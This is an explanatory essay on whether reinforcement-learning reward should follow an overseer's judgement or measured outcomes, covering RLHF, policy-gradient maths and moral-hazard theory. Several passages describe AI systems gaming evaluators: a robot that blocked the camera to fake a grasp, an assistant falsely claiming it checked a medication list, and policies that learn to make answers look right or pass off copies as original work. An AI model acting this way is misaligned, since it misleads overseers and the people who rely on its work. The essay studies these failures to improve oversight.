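# Should training reward track an overseer's best judgement of merit or actual quality?

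## Two ways to define a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. In a board game, the reward is easy to define, such as one for a win and zero for a loss. Medical advice and research summaries have no built-in score, so an overseer, who may be a person, a team or another model, has to decide what reward the work deserves.

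An overseer can look at the work and base the reward on how good it seems, or base it on how good the work really is by checking an answer key, running a test or waiting to see what happens. The two rewards often agree, and then nobody needs to choose. They differ when the overseer is missing something or when chance decides the result, and each method then sometimes rewards the policy for something it did not earn. The question is which method trains the policy better in these cases.

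### Learning a reward from comparisons

Much of today's chatbot training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and Atari video games. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip better fitted a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. They used the answers to train a neural network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the clips people preferred. They trained the policy on those scores and showed contractors new clips of its behaviour for more comparisons.

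Turning choices into scores takes a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the version for language models. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

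Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The training procedure fits the model by adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious.

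Chatbot training starts with an extra stage. In the recipe for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT inherited, developers first taught a language model to follow instructions from roughly 10,000 examples. They then fitted a reward model on comparisons for about 100,000 prompts, and finally trained the policy on about 100,000 more, using the reward model to score its answers. Lambert notes that most such recipes subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. Without some such restraint, a policy can end up producing nonsense that scores well.

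The data in this procedure record which answer a person picked, not which answer was true, and a person who mistakes a false answer for a true one will pick the false one. Even a reward model fitted perfectly to unlimited data will give that false answer the higher score, because that correctly predicts the person's choice. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers train the reward model on approval, so a policy can exploit "the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively".

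This differs from a more ordinary failure, in which the reward model mispredicts people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, reproduces an Atari experiment that shows the ordinary failure. The experimenters froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed. Fresh comparisons can repair that kind of error, since people who watch the new behaviour can mark it down, but they don't correct a mistake that the people themselves are making.

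Christiano and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the pipeline the same but replaced the contractors with a program that always preferred whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task. RLHF can therefore train a policy on either human judgement or actual quality, depending on where the labels come from. On some tasks, policies trained on human choices did better than policies trained directly on the task's own reward. The researchers' explanation is that people's choices may give the policy a reward that is easier to learn from.

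### The two rewards

A judged reward equals the overseer's best estimate of the work's merit, given the information the overseer has. An actual-quality reward comes from an answer key, a test or a realized result, whatever the overseer would have thought of the work. If $Q$ stands for how good an output really is, then in idealized form

$$R_{\text{judged}} = E[\,Q \mid \text{what the overseer knows}\,], \qquad R_{\text{actual}} = Q$$

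where $E[\,\cdot \mid \cdot\,]$ means the average to expect given the stated information. "Idealized" is doing some work there. Real overseers get tired and hurry, and they like confident prose, so their scores fall short of the best estimate they could have made.

RLHF produces a judged reward, and so does the now common practice of having a language model grade answers in place of a person. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training signals, also lists rewards based on the policy's own certainty or on agreement among many of its answers. These are also judged rewards, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer or give the same wrong answer most of the time.

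Most actual-quality rewards are used in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare an answer with the key or run the code. Developers often use both kinds of reward on the same model. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, starts with a round of preference training and then adds a small run on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model at large scale on reasoning problems with checkable answers, then finished with a stage that combined rewards from such problems with scores from preference-based reward models.

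Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make nearly the same distinction under other names. In "human prejudgement", an expert looks at a health assistant's advice and decides whether it is good. A "grounded reward" comes from the advice's consequences, measured by the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity after following it. They want much more use of grounded rewards because, they argue, a policy trained on prejudgement can't discover strategies its raters fail to appreciate.

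People as well as instruments can supply grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying one, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that it will be tasty is not. "Actual quality" is always inferred from some report or measurement, which may not capture what one wanted to measure. Heart rate and sleep, for example, are evidence about health, but a policy could improve both numbers without making anyone healthier.

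### Three things "quality" can mean

Suppose a man of 58 writes to a health assistant late in the evening to say that his chest has felt tight since dinner. Suppose one in ten people who send such a message is having a heart attack (the numbers here are invented).

One version of the assistant asks a couple of questions and sends him to the emergency department. He turns out to have heartburn, and he catches pneumonia in the waiting room. Another version tells him to take an antacid and go to bed. He does, and since it was only heartburn, he wakes up fine.

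On reflection, almost nobody would say that the second assistant gave better advice by sending the man to bed, but that follows if quality means the realized result. Suppose a heart attack does 20 points of harm if a hospital treats it in time and 100 if it runs its course in bed. If the man merely has heartburn, a night in the emergency department does 3 points of harm on average, nearly all of it from tedium, with an occasional infection, while going to bed does none. With a 10% chance of a heart attack, sending him to the hospital has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 points, and sending him to bed has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10 points. The hospital is clearly the better advice, even though he would have been better off in bed nine times out of ten.

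That comparison is about decision quality, which is the expected actual quality of an action given what the model knew or could have known when it acted. Lambert quotes an early version of the idea from *The Port-Royal Logic*, a seventeenth-century French textbook, which tells anyone deciding what to do to weigh "not only the good and evil in itself, but also the probability". Because decision quality also depends on what the model could have known, an assistant that never asked whether the pain had spread to the man's arm isn't excused by not knowing the answer.

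Quality can also refer to hidden facts about the output itself. Suppose the antacid reply ends by telling the man that the assistant has checked his medication list and found no conflict, when it never opened the list. A doctor who grades the reply sees a reassuring sentence, but the software's log shows that the sentence is false. This defect doesn't depend on chance, because it was there when the assistant wrote the reply, whatever happened to the man that night.

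The state of the man's heart was also already settled at ten o'clock, but neither the assistant nor the doctor could see it, so for the purposes of the decision it counts as luck. The unopened list is different because the assistant had access to the truth and the doctor did not. An information gap is anything relevant to quality that the model can act on but the overseer cannot see or understand. These gaps make a judged reward exploitable.

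Decision quality, a judged reward and an actual-quality reward are all expectations of actual quality $Q$, and they differ only in what they condition on. Decision quality is $E[\,Q \mid \text{the action and what the model could have known}\,]$. A judged reward conditions on what the overseer knows and averages over the rest. An actual-quality reward is $Q$ itself, since there is nothing left to average over.

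### What each reward pays for

In the table below, a doctor grades the assistant's reply before anyone knows how the night turned out. In the first four rows, the doctor understands the reply correctly. In the last two, the false claim about the medication list and invented reassurance about his symptoms persuade the doctor that careless advice was careful.

| Decision | Result | What happens | Judged reward | Actual-quality reward |
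|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | Hospital; all clear, home by midnight | High | High |
| Sound | Bad | Hospital; heartburn, then pneumonia | High | Low |
| Careless | Good | Bed; heartburn, fine by morning | Low | High, through luck |
| Careless | Bad | Bed; heart attack | Low | Low |
| Careless, looks careful | Good | Bed, with false claims; heartburn | High, through a false impression | High, through luck |
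| Careless, looks careful | Bad | Bed, with false claims; heart attack | High, through a false impression | Low |

When the overseer understands the reply, the judged reward matches the quality of the decision in every row, while the actual-quality reward is wrong in two. If the overseer is fooled, the judged reward is high for bad advice whatever happens to the man, and the actual-quality reward is low only if he has the heart attack. If he sleeps well, a careless answer containing a lie gets full reward under both definitions.

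Unearned reward, meaning reward above what the quality of the decision merits, can come from luck or from a false impression. The false impression looks more dangerous, because a policy can't learn to be lucky, but it can learn wording that reassures doctors, and the same wording will work on the next doctor.

False impressions of this kind appeared as soon as researchers tried the method. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to evaluators to be grasping it. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because people preferred clips of movements that looked like a grasp on a flat image, and training made those movements more common. The researchers fixed this case by drawing thick white lines into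 the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This gave evaluators the information they lacked, while reward still depended on their judgement. The researchers could instead have based the reward on a sensor that registered whether the object had left the table.

Both rewards can also be too low. The man who caught pneumonia had received good advice, but an actual-quality reward based on that evening alone would train the assistant away from giving it. A judged reward is too low when the work is better than the overseer realizes. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, a move that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in the program's favour. A panel of experts scoring the move on sight would have marked it down, but AlphaGo's win showed that it was good.

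### Where the question arose

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, set out the problem in a series of blog posts on "reward engineering", a term borrowed from the researcher Daniel Dewey. Christiano asked how an overseer who makes good decisions should score an agent so that the agent also learns to make good decisions. Christiano leaned towards basing the reward on the overseer's judgement, provided the overseer is better informed than the agent about what is good. This was partly because some decisions take decades to play out. No training run can wait that long, so somebody has to predict the consequences and include the prediction in the reward.

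In DeepMind's 2018 research agenda, Leike and colleagues proposed learning a reward model from a user's feedback and then optimizing it. They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledged that people cannot judge some outcomes unaided, such as machine code or the delayed effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, and suggested that models trained on easier tasks could help people evaluate the harder ones. In 2025, Silver and Sutton instead favoured basing the reward on measured consequences wherever such measurements exist.

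## Theory: when judged merit teaches the same lesson as actual quality

According to Christiano, the choice between the two rewards doesn't matter on average if the overseer knows more than the policy about what is good. For the policy, estimating the overseer's estimate of quality is then the same task as estimating quality itself.

Suppose the doctor who grades the health assistant knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and draws the right conclusions from it. The doctor will still sometimes give a high grade to a reply that turns out badly. But the assistant can't predict which replies the doctor will overrate, because the doctor's grades already take into account everything relevant the assistant knows. The assistant can therefore raise its average grade only by giving better replies.

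Christiano also stated the requirement as a property of the reward. A reward can fall short of capturing our preferences perfectly, as long as it captures them "for all that the agent can tell". When two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one we would prefer. (A reward turned upside down would also pass this test, so one has to add that more reward goes with better outcomes.) Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an undated page from a wiki on AI alignment, restates the condition: the overseer's score must be an "efficient estimate" of true value relative to the agent. If $R$ is the reward, $Q$ the actual quality, $a$ the action and $h$ everything the policy's choice depended on, one way to write this is

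$$E[\,R - Q \mid h, a\,] = 0$$

Here $h$ includes the prompt, any files the policy opened and its own earlier reasoning. The overseer can lack some of this, as long as learning it wouldn't change the overseer's estimate. The doctor doesn't need to know that the man typed his message on a phone, but does need to know that the assistant never opened his medication list. This condition is hard to meet because producing an answer can itself give the policy evidence about that answer. When the overseer lacks that evidence, training goes wrong in other ways.

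### Why the average update is the same

A policy has a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, which fix the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ of each action in each situation. Training moves the parameters in the direction that raises average quality. For any action the policy takes, let

$$d = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

This is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make that action more probable. The direction that raises average quality fastest, called the policy gradient, is then

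$$\nabla_\theta E[Q] = E[\,d \cdot Q\,]$$

Average quality in a given situation is a sum over actions of each action's probability times its expected quality. Shifting the parameters changes only the probabilities. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, $d$, so the slope of average quality is the average of $d$ times quality over the actions the policy takes. A training program can therefore sample some actions, multiply each $d$ by the reward that followed, and move the parameters by the average.

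Now replace $Q$ with the overseer's best estimate of it. Let $I$ stand for the overseer's information, and suppose that it includes $h$ and $a$. The law of iterated expectations allows one to compute an average in two stages, first within groups of similar cases and then across the groups. If each group contains the cases that look identical to the overseer, then every case in a group has the same situation and the same action, and so the same $d$:

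$$E[\,d \cdot Q\,] = E\big[\,E[\,d \cdot Q \mid I\,]\,\big] = E\big[\,d \cdot E[\,Q \mid I\,]\,\big] = E[\,d \cdot R_{\text{judged}}\,]$$

The two rewards give the same expected update for any $I$ that includes the situation and the action. If the overseer knows only those two things, the judged reward equals the decision quality of the action, given the information the policy had. If the overseer knows everything, including how the night turned out, the judged reward equals $Q$. That reward is wrong in individual cases, such as the man who caught pneumonia, but the errors cancel over enough patients.

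The derivation treats each step, including each question to the patient, as an action with its own expected quality, so it accounts for what the policy could have known. An assistant that skips a useful question loses reward at that step, even if its later advice was the best anyone could give without asking.

Some errors by the overseer also cancel. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard proof that one can subtract from the reward any amount $b(h)$ that depends on the situation alone:

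$$E[\,b(h) \cdot d \mid h\,] = b(h) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b(h) \cdot \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all actions add up to one, so training can't make every action more probable at once. A doctor who is equally harsh on every reply to a patient with chest pain therefore leaves the average update unchanged. Harm comes from errors that differ between replies to the same patient.

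### How much noise a good overseer removes

The two rewards can have the same average effect and still differ greatly in how many trials they need. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024 edition) describes the return that follows an action as a single-sample estimate of that action's value. Training on results uses one such sample when an informed overseer could have supplied the mean of the distribution.

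Rao-Blackwellization, named after C. R. Rao and David Blackwell, replaces an estimate with its conditional average. This reduces variance without adding bias. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers are only beginning to use the technique explicitly in training language models, although RLHF has long used related methods to reduce noise.

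Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, work out the saving for a long task. They have in mind a model that researches a question about a future event in several segments, each ending with an updated summary of its beliefs or a final forecast. One could wait for the event and apply the final reward $R$ to every segment, or have an overseer score each segment as it ends. Let $V_k$ be the expected final reward just before segment $k$. The ideal score for the segment is the amount by which it changed that expectation:

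$$r_k^* = V_{k+1} - V_k$$

Suppose a forecast earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and that finding a company's official filing raises the chance of a correct forecast from 50% to 70% (invented numbers). The ideal score for finding the filing is then +0.2. If training instead waits for the outcome and subtracts the 0.5 expected before the filing was found, the score is +0.5 when the forecast is correct and −0.5 when it is wrong. These scores still average 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, although each one is either too high or too low.

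Chai and colleagues prove that the segment's expected contribution to the gradient is the same under both methods, and that the variances satisfy

$$\operatorname{Var}(g_k^{\text{local}}) = \operatorname{Var}(g_k^{\text{global}}) - E\big[\,\lVert z_k \rVert^2 \operatorname{Var}(R \mid \mathcal{F}_{k+1})\,\big]$$

Here $g_k^{\text{local}}$ is the contribution using the overseer's score, and $g_k^{\text{global}}$ is the contribution using the final reward. The vector $z_k$ is the sum of the directions $d$ for all the actions in the segment, and $\mathcal{F}_{k+1}$ is the history up to the segment's end. The last term measures how uncertain the final reward still is at that point. The proof uses the same two-stage averaging as before. Once the segment is over, $z_k$ is fixed, and the average of $R - V_k$ over everything that might still happen is $V_{k+1} - V_k$. The local signal is therefore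 the average of the global one, without the variance around that average.

The theorem assumes that the overseer's scores are right on average for each history the policy can reach. This is stronger than the usual sense of calibration, in which answers given 0.8 turn out correct about 80% of the time. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time. An overseer who gives every attempt 0.65 is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but these scores give the policy no reason to prefer either action.

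The correct score also depends on the policy's later behaviour. A half-finished piece of research is worth more to a policy that will use it well, so $V_k$ changes during training, but the theorem holds the policy fixed. Chai and colleagues present the ideal score as a theoretical target, but the rubric they use averages marks for qualities such as the reliability of sources, and that average need not equal the change in expected reward. The variance result also applies to each segment separately. Comparing the noise in the whole gradient would require knowing how the errors in different segments are correlated.

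For an imperfect overseer, they suppose that scoring errors change the segment's gradient contribution by at most $b_k$, measured as a root-mean-square. The bias is then at most $b_k$ as well, and the overseer's signal is closer to the true gradient, in mean squared error, whenever

$$b_k < \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(g_k^{\text{global}})} - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(g_k^{\text{local}})}$$

The overseer's error is therefore acceptable if it is no larger than the amount by which the judgement reduces the spread. This bound is cautious because it counts random scoring errors as well as systematic ones, even though random errors average out.

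### Overseers learned from results

Reinforcement learning has long used an automated version of this kind of overseer. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second model, trained on results to predict the total reward still to come. After each step, the program computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

where $r$ is any reward received on that step and $\gamma$ is a factor, usually just below one, that discounts later reward. When no reward arrives along the way and $\gamma$ is one, this is the same difference as in the forecasting theorem. If the critic is accurate, the average of $\delta$ is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. Results train the critic, and the critic's estimates train the policy.

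A critic makes mistakes, especially early in training. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a proof that variance can still fall when the critic has a small approximation error, but that an error with a nonzero average shifts the target the policy learns from.

The critic runs only during training, so developers can give it information that the policy will never have, such as the exact state of a simulated world. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that the expected gradient is unchanged if the critic receives both the true state and the policy's history. Giving the critic the state without the history generally biases the gradient, no matter how accurate the critic is.

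One of their test tasks, Heaven-Hell, shows why. The agent comes to a fork with a good exit (heaven) on one side and a bad one (hell) on the other, and it can learn which is which only by visiting a priest elsewhere. A critic that receives only the state has the location of heaven but no record of whether the agent has visited the priest. It gives the same value to an agent that knows the way and one that will have to guess, so the policy gets no credit for finding out. An overseer who knows the right answer could make the same mistake by judging a research assistant's next step without considering what the assistant had learned when it chose that step.

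Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each setting. On both versions of Heaven-Hell, only the critic given both history and state produced a policy that solved the task. The state-only critic was competitive on one of the eight tasks. On the others it failed, settled on inferior behaviour or, in one case, improved and then collapsed. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the positive result to partial information about the state. Adding any signal about the hidden state to the policy's history keeps the value estimates unbiased.

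Baisero and Amato argue that knowing the hidden state can't make the training signal more informative, because the gradient depends only on the expected value given the policy's own history. Knowing the state adds variance around that value. A doctor who somehow knew that the man's heart was healthy would mark down the advice to go to hospital, while one who knew it was failing would mark the same advice up. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps because a critic otherwise has to work out from a long history what is probably going on. On this view, extra information helps make the estimate accurate, but an overseer who could already estimate the quality of the decision exactly would do better to ignore it.

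### Seventy per cent against sixty

Suppose a policy can handle a task in two ways. Action A succeeds 70% of the time and action B 60%, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. If the policy tries each action once, only A succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, only B succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, and they tie the other 54% of the time. When the results differ, the worse action scores higher 39% of the time.

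With $n$ trials of each, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}}$$

When $n$ is 180, the true gap of 0.1 equals two standard errors, and B still comes out ahead about 2% of the time. An overseer who knows the two success rates sees the gap on the first attempt.

The same numbers show what happens inside the gradient. Suppose the policy has one parameter and currently chooses each action half the time, so that $d$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the training program subtracts the average reward of 0.65. With the informed overseer, choosing A contributes 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.65) = 0.025, and choosing B contributes −0.5 × (0.60 − 0.65) = 0.025. Every attempt moves the policy towards A by the same amount. With results, the contributions are:

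| What happened | Probability | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 35% | +0.175 |
| A fails | 15% | −0.325 |
| B succeeds | 30% | −0.175 |
| B fails | 20% | +0.325 |

These also average 0.025, but their standard deviation is about 0.24, more than nine times that average. The update goes in the wrong direction on 45% of attempts. The variance is 0.05625, which equals the amount removed under the theorem's formula, 0.25 times the average of 0.21 and 0.24.

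Results can be even more misleading when the harm is rare and large, as with the man with chest pain. If a model sends ten men like him to bed during a training run, there is a 35% chance that none of them is having a heart attack, and the bad advice will appear to have done no harm. Even if every man with heartburn suffers exactly the average 3 points of harm in hospital, it takes about 130 men sent to bed and 130 sent to hospital before the gap of 5.3 points in expected harm equals two standard errors. The average update is right only because an occasional heart attack at home outweighs the many cases in which going to bed was fine, and a short training run may not include one.

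### Trading noise for error

All of this favours the overseer's judgement as long as it is right. Suppose the overseer knows A's success rate but overrates B, thinking it succeeds 75% of the time. The policy will learn B, and more training will make it choose B more reliably. The table below shows the effect of overrating B by different amounts. Its last column gives $n$, the number of trials of each action needed to estimate the gap between A and B from results alone as accurately as this overseer does. We find $n$ by setting $\sqrt{0.45/n}$ equal to the overseer's error.

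| Overseer overrates B by | Gap the overseer sees | What the policy learns | Trials of each for results to be as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 in A's favour | A | No finite number |
| 0.02 | 0.08 in A's favour | A | 1,125 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 in A's favour | A, at half the speed | 180 |
| 0.10 | None | Nothing | 45 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 in B's favour | B | 20 |

An overseer who is off by 0.05 still steers the policy toward the better action every time, while 180 trials of each action leave a small chance of picking the wrong one. The overseer favors the wrong action only if its errors on the two actions differ by more than the gap in their actual quality. If it overrates both by 0.2, the policy still learns to prefer the better one, because the error is the same for each.

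Choosing between judged merit and actual results is a trade between bias and variance. A result is right on average but noisy, and averaging $n$ results divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. A systematic error in judgement stays the same size however many times the overseer repeats it. The bound from Chai and colleagues compares the two signals on a single sample. Averaging $n$ independent samples divides both standard deviations by $\sqrt{n}$, so the error that the bound allows also shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 samples, the allowed error is 100 times smaller than with one, so an overseer whose judgement is a better signal than a single result may still be a worse signal than the average of 10,000.

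Judged reward therefore has the advantage over actual-quality reward when results are few, slow or dominated by luck. That advantage shrinks as results become easier to obtain. In mathematics with a reliable answer key, a program can check thousands of attempts at the same problem, and once the policy has written an answer, luck has no effect on whether it is correct. Larger gaps between actions also take fewer trials to detect. By the same two-standard-error rule, telling a 90% action from a 30% one takes only about three trials of each, though the rule is rough for such small numbers.

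An overseer is less likely to rank the best action first when there are many to choose from. With two actions, an overseer can be fairly inaccurate and still put them in the right order. With a thousand, the overseer only has to overrate one poor action by more than the gap in quality between it and the best one, and a policy that tries them all will find it. Random mistakes are less of a problem than a fixed bias, such as a preference for confident prose, because random mistakes average out. An overseer who randomly misreads one reply in twenty will usually read the same reply correctly the next time.

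### How much a result should count

Often the overseer can look at the decision and also find out what happened afterwards. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) studies a version of this problem in which an owner hires a worker whose effort the owner can't see. The payoff $x$ depends partly on the effort $a$ and partly on chance, and the contract sets the worker's pay $s(x)$. The worker dislikes both effort and risk. If the owner could see the effort, the contract could require it. Because the owner can't, pay has to depend on the payoff, so the worker is rewarded and punished partly for luck.

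Within the contract's limits on pay, the best contract satisfies

$$\frac{G'(x - s(x))}{U'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x,a)}{f(x,a)}$$

The functions $G$ and $U$ describe how much the owner and the worker value money, and a larger left-hand side means higher pay for a given payoff. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are constants, with $\mu$ positive. The function $f(x,a)$ gives the probability, or probability density, of each payoff at a given effort, and $f_a$ is how fast it changes as effort rises. The fraction on the right therefore measures the evidence a payoff gives about effort. It is positive for payoffs that extra effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely, and the contract adjusts pay accordingly.

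In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort equals the average time before a machine breaks down again. With one set of numbers, an owner who can see the effort pays a flat 0.25 and asks for an effort of 1. An owner who sees only how long the machine runs has to offer $(0.25 + 0.5x)^2$, where $x$ is the running time, and gets an effort of 0.5. This owner settles for less effort because running time also depends on luck, which makes effort more expensive to reward.

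The informativeness principle concerns any further signal $y$ that the owner might use. Adding it to the contract can make both sides better off if and only if $y$ provides information about the effort beyond what $x$ already provides. The signal is worthless when the joint probability splits as

$$f(x, y; a) = g(x,y) \cdot h(x,a)$$

because then effort affects the probabilities only through $x$. If the machine also contains a part outside the repairman's control, it helps to know which part failed. For the same running time, the repairman should get more when the failure was in the part he couldn't maintain. If a natural disaster destroys a crop, the size of the harvest reveals nothing about how hard the farm workers tried, and they shouldn't be blamed for it.

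Holmstrom starts from the payoff and asks whether to add supervision. For training, one can reverse the order by starting from what the overseer saw of the decision and asking whether to add the result. If the overseer already knows what the policy did and what information it had, the result adds nothing about either and deserves no weight in judging the decision. If the overseer can't tell whether the policy took action A or B, the result is weak evidence of which it took. Starting from even odds, a success raises the probability of A to 54% and a failure lowers it to 43%. If the overseer was already 95% sure of A, a success raises that to 95.7% and a failure lowers it to 93.4%.

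An overseer can also use results to decide what to investigate. Holmstrom describes contracts under which the owner pays for an investigation only after a sufficiently bad payoff, and the savings can outweigh the lost information. An overseer with too many transcripts to read could start with those that ended badly, though careless work that happened to end well would go unexamined.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* identifies a gap in Holmstrom's original result. His proof checks only whether the worker would gain from a small change in effort, and the principle can fail when this check isn't enough. But for almost all parameter values in the model, a signal that meets a stronger, global test of informativeness still has positive value.

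The employment model carries over to training only in part. Holmstrom assumes a worker who dislikes risk, because an employer can avoid the problem altogether with a worker who cares only about average pay. A policy trained on average reward resembles the second kind of worker, so rewarding results gives the right update in expectation. Noise in the results means that training needs more trials, whereas an employer would have to pay higher wages.

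The larger difference is that the owner in the model knows how likely each payoff is at each level of effort. A real overseer may see that the policy chose B but be wrong about how often B works. The result is then evidence about whether the overseer's opinion of B is right, though it adds nothing about what the policy did. Suppose the overseer believes that B succeeds 80% of the time, with the confidence that 20 earlier trials would justify. One success should raise the estimate to 81%, and one failure should lower it to 76%. After 20 results at B's true rate of 60%, the estimate is 70%, level with A, and further results at that rate put A ahead.

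## Theory: when the overseer knows less than the model

Christiano illustrates the problem with a model that is asked to draw a picture and copies an existing one with a few changes. This is bad work if the person wanted something original, but even an overseer much smarter than the model may be unable to tell. The model needs only one picture to copy, so to rule out copying, the overseer would have to check every picture the model could have used.

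Suppose an original picture is worth 1, a copy is worth 0.2, and half of the model's pictures are copies. (These numbers and the later ones about pictures are invented.) An overseer who can't tell them apart and honestly reports a best estimate gives every picture 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. That score is right on average, but it doesn't train the model to stop copying, because a copy gets the same score as an original. If copies also tend to look better, training will favour them.

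### What the best estimate leaves out

The two rewards have the same average effect when the overseer's information $I$ includes the situation and the action, because all the cases that look identical to the overseer then share the same $d$, the direction that makes the action more probable. When the overseer can't see part of what the policy did, cases that look identical can have different values of $d$. The law of total covariance gives the resulting error:

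$$E[\,d \cdot Q\,] = E[\,d \cdot R_{\text{judged}}\,] + E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(d, Q \mid I)\big]$$

The left side is the policy gradient. The first term on the right is the update that a judged reward produces, and the second is the part it misses. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. When a group of cases looks identical to the overseer, the judged reward replaces each case's quality with the group's average, so it doesn't capture any tendency within the group for certain choices by the policy to go with better work.

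Suppose the policy has one parameter, with $d$ equal to +0.5 for an original and −0.5 for a copy. The true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. If both receive a reward of 0.6, their contributions cancel and the gradient is zero. The missing covariance is 0.2, equal to the entire true gradient.

Information the overseer lacks does harm only if it is related to both what the policy did and how good the result was. The state of the man's heart adds nothing to the covariance, because the health assistant couldn't see it either and so couldn't adjust its advice to it. Whether the assistant actually opened the medication list can add to the covariance, because opening it is part of the assistant's behaviour.

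If the overseer recognizes some of the copies, the gradient recovers less than proportionally. When it recognizes one copy in five, the best estimate for the remaining pictures rises to about 0.64, and the gradient is 0.022, or 11% of its full size. When it recognizes half of the copies, the gradient is still only a third of its full size.

A judged reward can also push the model in the wrong direction, even if the overseer makes no mistakes with the information available. Suppose the overseer can see whether a picture is accomplished or clumsy, but not whether it is a copy. As before, half of the pictures are copies, and copies are more often accomplished.

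| Picture | Share that look accomplished | Worth if accomplished | Worth if clumsy | Average quality | Average judged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Copy | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

The overseer gives accomplished pictures 0.68 and clumsy ones 0.52, the true averages for each group, so it is perfectly calibrated. Copies still get a higher reward than originals, even though they are worth little more than half as much.

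### When the policy moves and the judge stays still

Calibration also depends on which policy produced the answers. Suppose a judge gives a reward of 0.9 to answers that look right and 0.1 to the rest. A first policy's answers look right 60% of the time. Of the answers that look right, 90% are right, and of the rest, 10% are. The policy is therefore right 58% of the time, and its average reward is also 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The judge is perfectly calibrated on this policy's answers.

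A second policy has learned to make 90% of its answers look right, but only 40% are right. Its average score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The judge applies the same rule as before, but an answer that looks right no longer has a 90% chance of being right. If 10% of the other answers are still right, that chance has fallen to about 43%. Training on this judge's scores will favour the second policy over the first, although the second gives fewer right answers.

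One fix is to keep recalibrating the judge on the policy's latest answers. Suppose half the training answers now come from each policy. Of the answers that look right, 62% are right, so the recalibrated judge scores those 0.62 and still scores the rest 0.1.

| Policy | Looks right | Is right | Reward from the original judge | Reward from the recalibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 58% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
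| Second | 90% | 40% | 0.82 | 0.57 |

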